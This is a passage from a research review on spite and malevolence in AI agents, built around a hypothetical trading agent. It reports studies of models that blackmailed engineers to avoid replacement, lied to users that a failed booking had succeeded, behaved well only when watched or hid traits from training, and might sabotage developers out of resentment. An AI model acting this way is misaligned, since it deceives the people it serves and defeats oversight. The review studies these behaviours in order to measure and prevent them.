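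Sorting the directions into ten groups by similarity put "spiteful", "vengeful" and "vindictive" in a group with "smug" and "triumphant", and "angry" and "hostile" in another. If the model also uses these concepts differently in practice, training an assistant to be less angry could leave its spite largely unaffected. An agent that ruins a rival out of spite might do so in a triumphant mood, and an evaluator looking for signs of anger could miss it.

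### Whether a calm reply hides an emotion

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, warns that training models not to express emotions may leave the underlying patterns in place and teach models to mask them. It describes this masking as a form of learned deception that could spread to other behaviour.

This is a prediction, because the study did not train any model to hide emotions. The desperation experiment shows that an internal pattern can change what a model does without appearing in its text. But the researchers added that pattern from outside. The experiment doesn't show that penalising emotional language would make a model keep the pattern and hide it. Such training could instead weaken the pattern or its link to cheating.

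Another experiment in the study looked at hidden emotion more directly. The researchers generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion but displays another. In one, Cameron has just lost a promotion and feels desperate, but calmly tells a colleague that there will be other chances. The researchers used these dialogues to extract a second set of directions, which they had hoped would track a character's private emotional state.

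Instead, these directions seemed to represent deflecting an emotion. They were most active on statements such as "I am not angry" in situations where anger would be natural, and had little in common with the directions for the emotions themselves. The researchers steered the model as it wrote lines for David, who owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him. Steering towards fear deflection made David insist that he wasn't afraid of anything. Steering away from ordinary fear made him explain his problem without sounding frightened.

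A developer training a trading agent against spite wants it to respond to a theft the way David does in the second case, by dealing with the problem. But an agent that insists it bears no grudge might look just as good to a rater who only reads its replies.

Anger deflection was active when the assistant calmly answered users who insulted it, and also while it wrote a politely worded blackmail email. The evidence suggests that the assistant was not secretly angry either time. The ordinary anger direction was not active in the replies to insults, and was only weakly active in the email. Steering with the deflection directions also had little or no effect on how often the model blackmailed anyone. If these directions represented hidden anger, strong steering with them should probably have increased blackmail, as moderate steering with ordinary anger did.

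The model has learned what hiding an emotion looks like, and it can use this knowledge in its own replies. Training could therefore strengthen masking, but a composed reply is not in itself a sign of hidden malice. To test this directly, researchers could take two copies of a model and penalise hostile language in only one. They would then provoke both, compare their directions for ordinary anger and for spite, and check whether the penalised copy had become less honest about other things.

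### Assistants trained to deny having emotions

The persona selection model gives a reason to expect masking. Marks and colleagues consider an assistant that is warm and personable but says it has no emotions. Most of us would suspect a person who behaved this way of hiding their feelings, and might think them dishonest. A language model that has learned about people from their writing could infer the same about the Assistant, and then portray it as dishonest in other ways.

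A similar problem could arise if developers train an assistant to respond eagerly however badly users treat it. The model might infer that the Assistant is frustrated and lying about it. Marks and colleagues hope that any resulting dishonesty would be limited to white lies. They also consider interfering as little as possible with how the assistant expresses emotions, but note that these emotions might not be authentic, since the assistant would probably copy those common in its pretraining text. They don't know which approach is best.

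The argument applies most directly to spite in cases of mistreatment. If the model portrays the Assistant as believing that it deserves moral consideration and that people have treated it badly, it might also portray the Assistant as resentful. Marks and colleagues worry that such an assistant could take revenge by sabotaging its developer's work. Training it to deny having moral status, even if meant to make it agreeable, could add to the resentment and give it a motive for revenge if the model interpreted the denial as a forced lie.

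How far this applies depends on the model's pretraining data, which now includes many conversations in which chatbots say they have no feelings. A model might learn from these that such denials are normal for AI assistants and not dishonest. For scripted answers about emotions, Marks and colleagues similarly propose first teaching the model that developers train assistants to give them, so that it has an innocent explanation.

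They also suggest preferring an honest refusal to a convenient falsehood. An assistant that must keep its system prompt confidential should say that it can't reveal the prompt rather than claim that it has none. Developers could likewise train the trading agent to respond to a theft by saying that it objects and will claim compensation, but will not destroy the thief's goods. This would teach the agent restraint without teaching it to claim that it doesn't mind. Nobody has tested whether this difference in wording affects spite.

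### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The white-bear task resembles prompting much more than training. A person told not to think about a bear has to keep the instruction in mind, and a language model told not to mention one has the instruction in its context. Training changes the model's weights, and the training text is no longer in the model's context when it is used. An agent trained to settle thefts fairly doesn't need a reminder about revenge in every negotiation. The experiments on forbidden words therefore apply to developers who write "never take revenge" in a system prompt, but provide little evidence about the effects of changing the agent's habits by fine-tuning.

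Ironic process theory also depends on fatigue or distraction weakening one mental process while another carries on. After standard training, a language model has no separate process that searches for distractions and no monitor that checks for spiteful thoughts. A standard model also does roughly the same amount of computation for each token at a given context length, so a harder question doesn't drain a reserve needed for self-control. The extra text that Mann and colleagues call "load" increases the distance between the instruction and the reply. This may weaken the instruction's effect, but it is different from making a person remember a number while suppressing a thought.

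Models that reason in writing before they act come closer to having a monitor. The trading agent might write a plan, check it for anything vengeful, and revise it. Each check would put the idea of revenge back into the agent's context, and a long task might leave less room for checking. This could make failures more likely in demanding situations, but the human results can't establish that, so researchers would have to show it in models.

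The human experiments also mostly measure how often people have a thought, whereas spite is a motive. An agent can think about revenge to avoid it or to predict what a rival will do, and an agent that never mentions revenge might still destroy a rival's goods. The desperation experiment is a better guide than the white bear experiment because researchers changed the model's internal state and measured what it did. Researchers could similarly steer the trading agent towards and away from "spiteful" before and after anti-malevolence training. If the same amount of steering made it destroy just as many goods after training, the training would not have weakened the link between spite and action, even if the agent rarely mentioned revenge.

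## How penalising spiteful outputs can favour concealment

An agent that hurts its rivals only when nobody is looking behaves during checks like an agent with no spite, so it escapes penalties. So do the pretenders in the Waluigi argument that never slip during training. If developers penalise visible spite until it is gone, most of the spite that remains will be the kind their checks miss.

### The selection argument

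Suppose a company runs many versions of its trading agent and repeatedly discards the ones it catches being spiteful. At the start, 90% of the agents have no spite, 5% are openly spiteful and ruin rivals whenever they can, and 5% are conditionally spiteful and ruin rivals only where no penalty applies. In each round, the company discards half of the openly spiteful agents and none of the others.

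| | Sincere | Openly spiteful | Conditionally spiteful | Conditional share of all spiteful agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| After one round | 92.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 67% |
| After five rounds | 94.6% | 0.16% | 5.3% | 97% |

The conditionally spiteful share rises slightly, but only because there are fewer agents in total. No agent has become more spiteful or better at hiding spite, and the proportion of spiteful agents has fallen from 10% to 5.4%. But the spite that the company's tests can detect has fallen by 97%, and the penalties would backfire if the company mistook this for the overall fall in spite.

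The result also assumes that the company never catches a conditionally spiteful agent. If it caught even 5% of them in each round, they would make up 4.1% of the total after five rounds and 0.4% after fifty.

*A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that scheming, where a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, may be hard to prevent because it can score as well as sincere good behaviour, or better. In the example, the conditionally spiteful agents only tie with the sincere ones. They would do better if the company also rewarded agents for finishing ahead of their rivals and failed to notice some of the damage. If their number grew by 10% each round as a result, they would make up 12.6% of the agents after ten rounds, which is more than all the spiteful agents at the start. That growth would come from the reward, though, and would happen even without penalties.

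### Training one model instead of choosing among many

Developers usually train a single network rather than selecting among many existing agents. They use gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's parameters, each meant to improve its score. If the model has no conditional spite at the start, there is none for selection to favour, but training could still create the condition that the spite depends on.

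Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples changes a model in two ways at once. It shifts the model's general tendencies, and it teaches the model tendencies tied to particular contexts. Penalties could have the same two effects. Suppose the log-odds of a spiteful act are *a* in every situation, plus *b* when the situation resembles training:

log-odds in training = a + b

log-odds elsewhere = a

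Both *a* and *b* start at 0, so the agent is spiteful half the time, both in training and elsewhere. Each penalty lowers *a* and *b* equally because they contribute equally to the penalised act. When the log-odds of spite in training reach −6, a 0.25% chance, *a* and *b* are both −3, and the chance of spite elsewhere is 4.7%.

The penalties have therefore reduced spite even outside training, from 50% to 4.7%. But the agent, which was at first equally spiteful in both settings, is now 19 times as spiteful outside training as inside it. A more conspicuous cue would widen the gap. If the cue counted double, so that the log-odds in training were *a* + 2*b*, *a* would account for only a fifth of the change, and spite outside training would fall only to 23%. With no cue, spite would fall to 0.25% everywhere.

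These numbers are only illustrative, since a real network has billions of parameters. But the example suggests why developers should penalise spite in many kinds of situation. If no single cue predicts the penalty, more of the change has to come from weakening the general tendency.

A pattern like this has appeared in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave safety training to models that had learned reward hacking on programming tasks. The training prompts resembled ordinary chats. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks as agents. The training may have worked best in the kind of situation it covered, so this result doesn't mean that the models were hiding anything.

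### What concealment requires

Spite can stay hidden only if it persists through training and the agent's behaviour depends on some difference between situations that carry a penalty and situations that don't. The agent doesn't need a plan or any idea that an overseer exists, and the agent in the log-odds example has neither. Some researchers study systems that deliberately evade oversight, but such evasion would take more foresight than anything described here.

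Slight differences between users can be enough for a model to learn when to behave badly. In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, now old model, to win approval from simulated users. Some of these users wanted a chatbot therapist to endorse their harmful impulses. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such endorsement, the model learned to recognise them from their profiles and behaved well with almost everyone else.

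In one test, a restaurant owner called Mateo confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife. His message stayed the same, and only one detail of his profile changed. The model offered to help him explore the causes of his anger when the profile described him as receptive to feedback about it. When the profile instead described him as easily swayed by the chatbot, the model told him that his family and staff were weak and that he should make them more fearful.

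A penalty works if either condition fails. If tests look exactly like real trades, the agent can't be restrained in one and spiteful in the other. If its spite is only a habit of answering theft with destruction, training it to claim compensation instead may replace the habit everywhere. Developers could check for this by leaving some kinds of provocation out of training and then testing the agent on them. If spite fell as much in those cases as in the penalised ones, the improvement would probably be general, though the agent could still be treating both as tests.

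### Subtler manipulation after safety training

Williams and colleagues also found that blocking one harmful behaviour can lead a model to another that is harder to notice. In one task, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before they could reinforce the behaviour. This stopped the lying, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The model agreed that subtitles could be tiring, suggested trying a shorter film first, and never mentioned the error.

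Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour in the other tasks. The researchers tried four versions, including one that trained the model against the harmful conversations instead of just discarding them, but none was clearly best.

Adding ordinary safety data was less effective. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy task, but it improved the model's results on standard tests. On a test of toxic language, where lower is better, the model scored 0.12 before any of this training and 0.04 after learning to give harmful advice with safety data mixed in. A developer relying on that test would have thought the harmful model was safer than the original.

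These results don't require a hidden motive. The model still earned approval by keeping users happy, and once the filter blocked lying, discouraging the booking was another way to keep them happy. The trading agent could change similarly if developers penalised it for destroying goods but still rewarded it for finishing ahead. It might delay a rival's deliveries or spread doubts about the rival's credit. Scoring the agent on its own profits would remove the incentive to finish ahead, whereas more penalties might only change how it harms the rival.

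### Overt and covert prejudice after feedback training

No one has measured whether penalties make a model's spite less visible without reducing it. The closest measured cases concern racial prejudice, which developers already train models not to express. Prejudice doesn't require wanting anyone to suffer, so these cases are evidence about how training affects a trait's visible and hidden forms, not about spite itself.

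In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared how models described African Americans with how they judged speakers of African American English when the prompt never mentioned race. They put tweets into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. Many of the tweets were paired with a standard American English version that had the same meaning, so differences in the model's response to the two versions had to come from the dialect.

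*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, a 2024 preprint, studies the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. Both models are long superseded. The preprint lists the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans or with African American English.

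| Prompt | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Shows only the dialect | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

The researchers rated how favourable each model's adjectives were, from −2 to 2. When the prompt named the group, the average rose from near zero to 1.05. When it showed only the dialect, the change from −1.15 to −1.03 was not statistically significant.

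The covert prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers.

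This supports part of the concealment argument. The visible prejudice mostly disappeared while the covert prejudice stayed, so a developer who checked only what the model wrote about African Americans would have been badly misled. But there is no clear sign that the training strengthened the covert prejudice, and nobody had trained against it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

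The feedback may even have made the bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's replies during training, often prefer standard English to African American English.

### When a model no longer recognises the subject

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, comparing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. The researchers explicitly asked the model how far it agreed with statements such as that black is related to a revolver. They also tested it implicitly, asking it to match the words "black" and "white" with items such as a wallet and a revolver, without mentioning race. After post-training, the model showed more bias on the implicit test, where bias is less visible.

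Post-training reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in the matching task, the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 50% on this task.

This seems to have happened because the post-trained model no longer treated the matching task as being about race. The researchers found that post-training had made a smaller Llama 3 model more likely to represent "black" and "white" as colours in ambiguous prompts. When they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained 70B model's score in the matching task fell to 38.5%. Sun and colleagues think the safety training takes effect only once the model recognises that race is involved.

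They tested this by fine-tuning the smaller model to be more aware of race, using 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" referred to people. Biased matches fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, and biased answers to explicit prompts fell too. Some versions avoided answering about 17% of the questions in a follow-up test, but this dropped to 3.7% when they changed only the model's earlier layers.

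The 91.4% may not all reflect prejudice, because Sun and colleagues count a match as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial. If the model was processing the words as colours, some of the increase may come from the associations of the colour black in ordinary writing. Under either interpretation, the model wasn't strategically hiding a view about race.

An agent trained against spite could fail in a similar way. It might refuse to "take revenge" on a supplier but agree to "make an example of an unreliable partner", because it doesn't recognise the second request as retaliation. Developers would need to teach the agent to recognise retaliation however someone describes it, since penalising the word "revenge" more heavily wouldn't help.

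### Newer tests of hidden prejudice

More recent work complicates the picture of models that appear unprejudiced but have a hidden bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias got worse when the prompt named the dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable judgements when the prompt named the racial group. The wording may explain the difference, since developers have probably trained models more on statements about race than on labels for dialects.

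Kondapally and colleagues also trained against the covert bias by fine-tuning models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced bias for several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated each tweet separately. The improvement was less consistent when the model saw the two versions side by side. So training can reduce a covert bias that developers know how to measure, but the benefit may not carry over fully to other kinds of question.

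Some apparent covert prejudice may have another cause. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten open models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English. The effects were small (d = 0.18 and 0.12), and differences between dialects were only modestly larger than those from trivial changes, such as whether a person liked red or blue.

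Pidgin also made some opposite adjectives, such as "loud" and "quiet", more likely at the same time, whereas a coherent stereotype should raise one and lower the other. Both of these varieties were harder for the models to predict than standard English, so unfamiliar text may account for part of the effect. Abdullah and Orji did not compare models before and after safety training, so we can't tell from their results whether such training hid a previously visible prejudice.

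In a preliminary study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann gave models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was more common among Black or white Americans. The names made no difference to approvals but affected the models' internal activity. Amplifying this internal difference could reverse many decisions, and a small amount of fine-tuning could also make the models discriminate. As with other steering experiments, the reversals don't show that the difference normally affects decisions.

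Refusals can also hide bias. According to *Silenced Biases* (2025), many benchmarks count a refusal as a good answer, so they can miss biases that appear once researchers stop the model from refusing. A test for spite could fail in the same way, because evaluators learn very little about what an agent would do to a thief if it declines to say.

### Training honesty separately

One reply to the Center on Long-Term Risk's warning about sneakier misalignment is that developers can train honesty separately. They would penalise the trading agent for spiteful acts and also teach it to report its intentions truthfully. If any spite survived the penalties, the agent would admit it when asked.

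*A Case for Model Persona Research* offers some support for this, citing an experiment in which fine-tuning on a limited set of honest answers made a model more honest in situations the training didn't cover. The persona account would predict this, since someone who is honest about one thing is usually honest about others.

However, the selection argument applies to honesty too. If developers reward answers that sound honest, a convincing liar gets as much reward as a truthful agent. Developers can avoid this by training on questions whose answers they can check, such as whether the agent completed a delivery. But they can't check the agent's motives in the same way, and it could learn to be truthful only about things people can verify.

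An honest agent would also need to know its own motives, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. Some of the misaligned models that Weckauff and colleagues tested denied being misaligned. But Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Vaugrante and colleagues in which misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, then lowered the rating after further training corrected them.

Developers could test whether honesty training makes an agent more likely to admit spite, using copies of the agent that they have deliberately made spiteful. They would give some of the copies honesty training that never mentions spite, then ask all of them how they would treat a thief. If the copies with honesty training admitted their spite more often, and agents without spite did not start confessing to it, developers could use honesty training to find spite that penalties had missed.

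Developers would also have to avoid penalising admissions of spite. An agent that says it wants to ruin a thief, but doesn't do it, has given its developers useful information. If they penalise the statement as they would the act, they teach the agent to keep quiet, much as penalising emotional language might teach a model to mask its emotions.

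## Filtering cruelty out of training data or adding better examples

Penalties come only after a model has learned how people take revenge, so some researchers would rather change its training data. Developers could remove cruel text before pretraining so that the model never learns cruelty. They could also add text about AI systems that behave well, so that the assistant has a better character to draw on.

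### Filtering that withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

The best evidence that filtering can remove something rather than just suppress it comes from research on dangerous biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents on subjects related to biological weapons. Another language model had listed key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. The strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8% to 9% of the training documents.

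The filtered models kept their general knowledge, but they did no better than chance on the filtered subjects when the researchers scored each possible answer separately so that the models couldn't compare the options. The researchers then tried to teach the subjects back by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this for all 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of the strongest of those safeguards but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

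This is much closer to removal than what researchers found after training models against toxic language. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its prompt, and no defence in the study withstood such a prompt combined with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also think that an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data, since the biology documents they used came from a project that cost over $200,000. But examples of spite cost almost nothing to write, and Lulla and colleagues needed only 36 questionnaire items to shift models' antisocial traits.

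### Why spite is harder to filter than a fact

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its training text, but not against propensities such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. They tested models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Maini and colleagues had found that, after safety training, these models were sometimes easier to jailbreak.

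Spite looks much more like a propensity than like knowledge. To ruin a rival, the trading agent only has to know that the rival values its goods and that goods can burn, and it needs to know both for ordinary business.

Revenge is also far more common in text than virology. Suppose that in a dataset of 500 million documents, one in 100,000 describes a particular laboratory method and one in 50 describes revenge. A filter that catches 99% of each would leave 50 documents on the method and 100,000 on revenge. Fifty documents may be too few for a model to learn a difficult technique, but 100,000 are plenty for it to learn a motive that most children understand.

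The filter would also have to recognise revenge. Searching for the word "revenge" would discard *Hamlet* and many histories of war, but keep a proud account of ruining a neighbour that never used the word. When Vetter and colleagues looked for the web documents that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment, they found villain stories, but also first-person accounts of abuse, reports of vigilantes that framed the harm as self-defence, and sarcastic posts on many subjects. For some features, no single topic made up more than 10% of the top documents, so filtering by topic would miss most of them. A filter broad enough to catch everything would remove much of what people have written about conflict, and the model might then fail to anticipate cruelty in others.

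### Toxic data that made a model easier to detoxify

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive and unrestricted discussion. 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each level.

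Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to represent them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If N concepts share M dimensions, the largest overlap between any two directions, measured as cosine similarity without its sign, is at least

√((N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M))

For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this comes to 0.43. Li and colleagues trained toy models of that size and found that patterns rare in the training data overlapped most with others. The overlap shrank as the rare patterns became more common.

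Steering a model along one direction also moves it along any overlapping direction. If the direction for toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for slang, subtracting 10 units of toxicity would also remove 8 units of slang, compared with 4 units at an overlap of 0.4. A model that has read very little toxic text might therefore be hard to detoxify without damaging something else.

The larger models matched this prediction. When the training data included 4chan text, simple classifiers recognised toxic text slightly better from the activity of the model's attention heads, and were especially accurate with some heads. The table shows how toxic the models' own writing was, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one standard set of prompts.

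| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering away from toxicity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after every treatment. The 2.6 in the last row overstates the method's benefit, because steering that strong also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its prediction error, or loss, from 2.62 to 3.23. The result for weak steering is more convincing. It reduced toxicity to 16.3 with a loss of 2.65, while strong steering of the clean model reduced toxicity only to 19.8 and raised its loss from 2.60 to 2.88. Above 10% 4chan text, steering became less effective, though it still worked better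 than on the clean model.

This is evidence that training on toxic data makes toxicity easier to suppress, but not that it helps remove it. Anyone who switched off the steering would have a more toxic model than one trained on clean text, which is a serious drawback for developers who release their models' weights. Li and colleagues did not test how well the detoxification lasted through further fine-tuning.

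The case for adding cruel text is even weaker for spite. The clean dataset in this study was unusually clean, whereas ordinary pretraining text is full of people getting back at each other. Sofroniew and colleagues easily extracted a "spiteful" direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5. This study's result is therefore a reason to avoid heavy filtering, but it doesn't justify adding more cruel text.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

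Text about AI may matter more than text about cruelty in general, because a model learns from it what sort of character an AI assistant is. Marks and colleagues point out that many AIs in fiction, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, are bad role models. They propose adding stories to the training data in which AIs behave admirably.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One learned from ordinary text, and another from ordinary text with most material about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations, misbehaving in one model's set and behaving well in the other's.

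The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered about two thirds of the scenarios, and the researchers used the rest to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

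| Pretraining data | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Documents about malign AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Documents about benign AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It is less clear whether the malign documents did harm, since a model guessing at random would score 50%. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity.

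The results depend on when the documents are added. When the researchers added malign documents only at the very end of pretraining, the rate of misaligned choices rose to 74% and was still 46% after post-training. Adding benign documents at that stage also worked. With less than a tenth as many, the rate after post-training was 15%, nearly as good as when they were added throughout pretraining. Developers could therefore try this on an existing model without starting again.

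The benign documents often described an AI that considered the harmful action and then rejected it. A comparable document for the trading agent would include the theft and the temptation to destroy everything the thief owns, and then explain why the agent claims compensation instead. Stories that merely showed AIs in a good light did much worse. Some were classic novels with an AI character added, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful, loyal AI companion. Tice and colleagues think the stories may have contained too little about AI behaviour, or the models may have been unable to generalise from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions. The successful documents also closely resembled the test, which probably helped.

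None of the scenarios measured spite. The closest was a personality test with a question about whether it is acceptable to destroy someone's business as payback for damage to one's own. Before post-training, the model trained with benign documents scored lower on psychopathy and Machiavellianism than the one trained on ordinary text. The filtered model scored higher on the dark traits, apparently because it had learned so little about how an AI system behaves that its answers were closer to random. Post-training removed most of these differences.

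For the traits closest to spite, the documents had a modest effect that mostly did not last. They also did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The improvement on the AI-risk scenarios lasted better, persisting through fine-tuning on more than 700 million tokens of programming exercises and multiple-choice questions. Each model came from a single training run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

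### Whether fiction taught Claude to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail engineers in a test where a fictional company planned to replace the model. A year later Anthropic blamed this behavior on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

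There is some independent evidence that an assistant's apparent motives draw on stories about AI. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Claude's post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that goal. But the opening words implied that the model had a secret goal, so it may only have filled in the most familiar one.

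Anthropic describes two remedies on its Alignment Science blog. The first was to train Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises users who face ethical dilemmas. This cut the misbehaviour to zero, even though the chats contained only advice and the tests required the model to act with tools. The second was to train Claude on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about its constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants it to have. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of tests, while models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never done so.

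The success of these remedies doesn't show what caused the blackmail, because training a model to give ethical advice might reduce blackmail whatever the cause. A direct test would be to pretrain a model without the evil-AI stories and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. Tice and colleagues came closest to this. Their filtered model made fewer misaligned choices, but the filter also removed technical articles and most other writing about AI. A perfect score on the blackmail test is also weaker evidence if models can detect that it is a test. And using blackmail to avoid replacement is self-protection rather than spite.

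The experiments by Vetter and colleagues count against the simplest version of the explanation, that training on text about villains is enough to make an assistant villainous. Training on human-written villain text, even when the text was formatted as answers to questions, made at most 4.6% of replies misaligned, and 32% of replies in that highest case were incoherent. Human-written documents chosen at random had much the same effect. The villain text did change the models internally. For 21 of 23 features, fine-tuning on the documents that most strongly activated a feature made that feature more active.

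These experiments gave finished assistants at most 1,000 documents, so they can't rule out an effect of the far larger amounts in pretraining. But the persona account offers another explanation, which is that a story about a cruel duke is much weaker evidence of what an AI assistant is like than a story about a cruel AI. The same villain material did cause some misalignment after a language model had rewritten it as an assistant's own replies. If this explanation is right, developers would gain more from adding examples of AI characters who respond well to being wronged than from removing cruelty of every kind. Marks and colleagues add that such examples matter most for traits that are rare in fiction, such as an AI being comfortable with being switched off. An AI that bears no grudge after a theft is probably rare in fiction too.

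### Side effects of training for a good character

Adding better examples can also make a model less capable. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the synthetic documents about benign AIs lowered average scores on seven standard tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining. Documents about malign AIs lowered it to 54%, so the moral content probably didn't cause the drop.

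Training for one good trait can also weaken another. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous draft, examined versions of Qwen-2.5-7B that other researchers had trained towards 11 different characters, including loving, good, humorous, sarcastic and misaligned. A list of 10 to 15 first-person statements defined each character. The model first learned to prefer a stronger model's in-character replies to its own, then trained on its own written reflections about the character. Language models judged the results by comparing pairs of replies to moral dilemmas, without knowing which model had written each reply. On the draft's scale, a gain of 120 points means a model's score has doubled.

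On average, training raised the intended trait by 156 points. Training for goodness raised goodness by only 15, probably because the original model had already been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Every other kind of character training lowered goodness, even training the model to be loving. Training for goodness also made the model less loving. The loving model didn't necessarily become cruel, but a developer who measured only warmth would miss its loss of goodness.

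The sarcastic model is more worrying. It scored 140 points above the original on misalignment, while the model trained to be misaligned gained only 115. The link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared when the original model was only prompted to be sarcastic, because the judges took the sarcasm for an obvious performance. A company that trained its trading agent to have a dry, mocking style might therefore undo some of its anti-malevolence training without noticing.

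The researchers also found that, in the model they tested, loving training withstood contrary prompts better than misaligned training did. They gave the loving, sarcastic and misaligned models prompts that asked for one of the other characters. Training accounted for 95% of the variation in how loving the models seemed, and the prompt for only 5%. For misalignment, the prompt accounted for 57%, and a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned training. The study covers one small and now dated model, and its judges included the character-trained models themselves. The researchers acknowledge in their draft that a misaligned model may be a poor judge.

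## Whether a system without malice can still predict malicious opponents

Even if training removes all of the trading agent's spite, the agent will still meet rivals who want to ruin it. It has to predict their actions to protect itself, and training against malice could make this harder.

### Having, representing and portraying malice

An agent has malice if it wants others to lose or suffer. It represents malice if it can work out what a malicious person would do, as a detective does with a murderer. It portrays malice if it writes or acts as a malicious character, such as the bully in a training exercise for negotiators.

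People can understand or act out malice without being malicious. Psychologists make a related distinction between inferring what others feel (cognitive empathy) and sharing those feelings (affective empathy). Lulla and colleagues worry that an AI system with only cognitive empathy could use it to manipulate people. The trading agent needs the same ability for defence, so that it can tell when a rival wants to hurt it.

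An agent's willingness to portray malice is a poor guide to whether it can predict malicious opponents. It may recognise a threatening letter even if it refuses to write one. Skill at writing convincing villains also doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice when a rival behaves maliciously.

### How removing the trait could damage the concept

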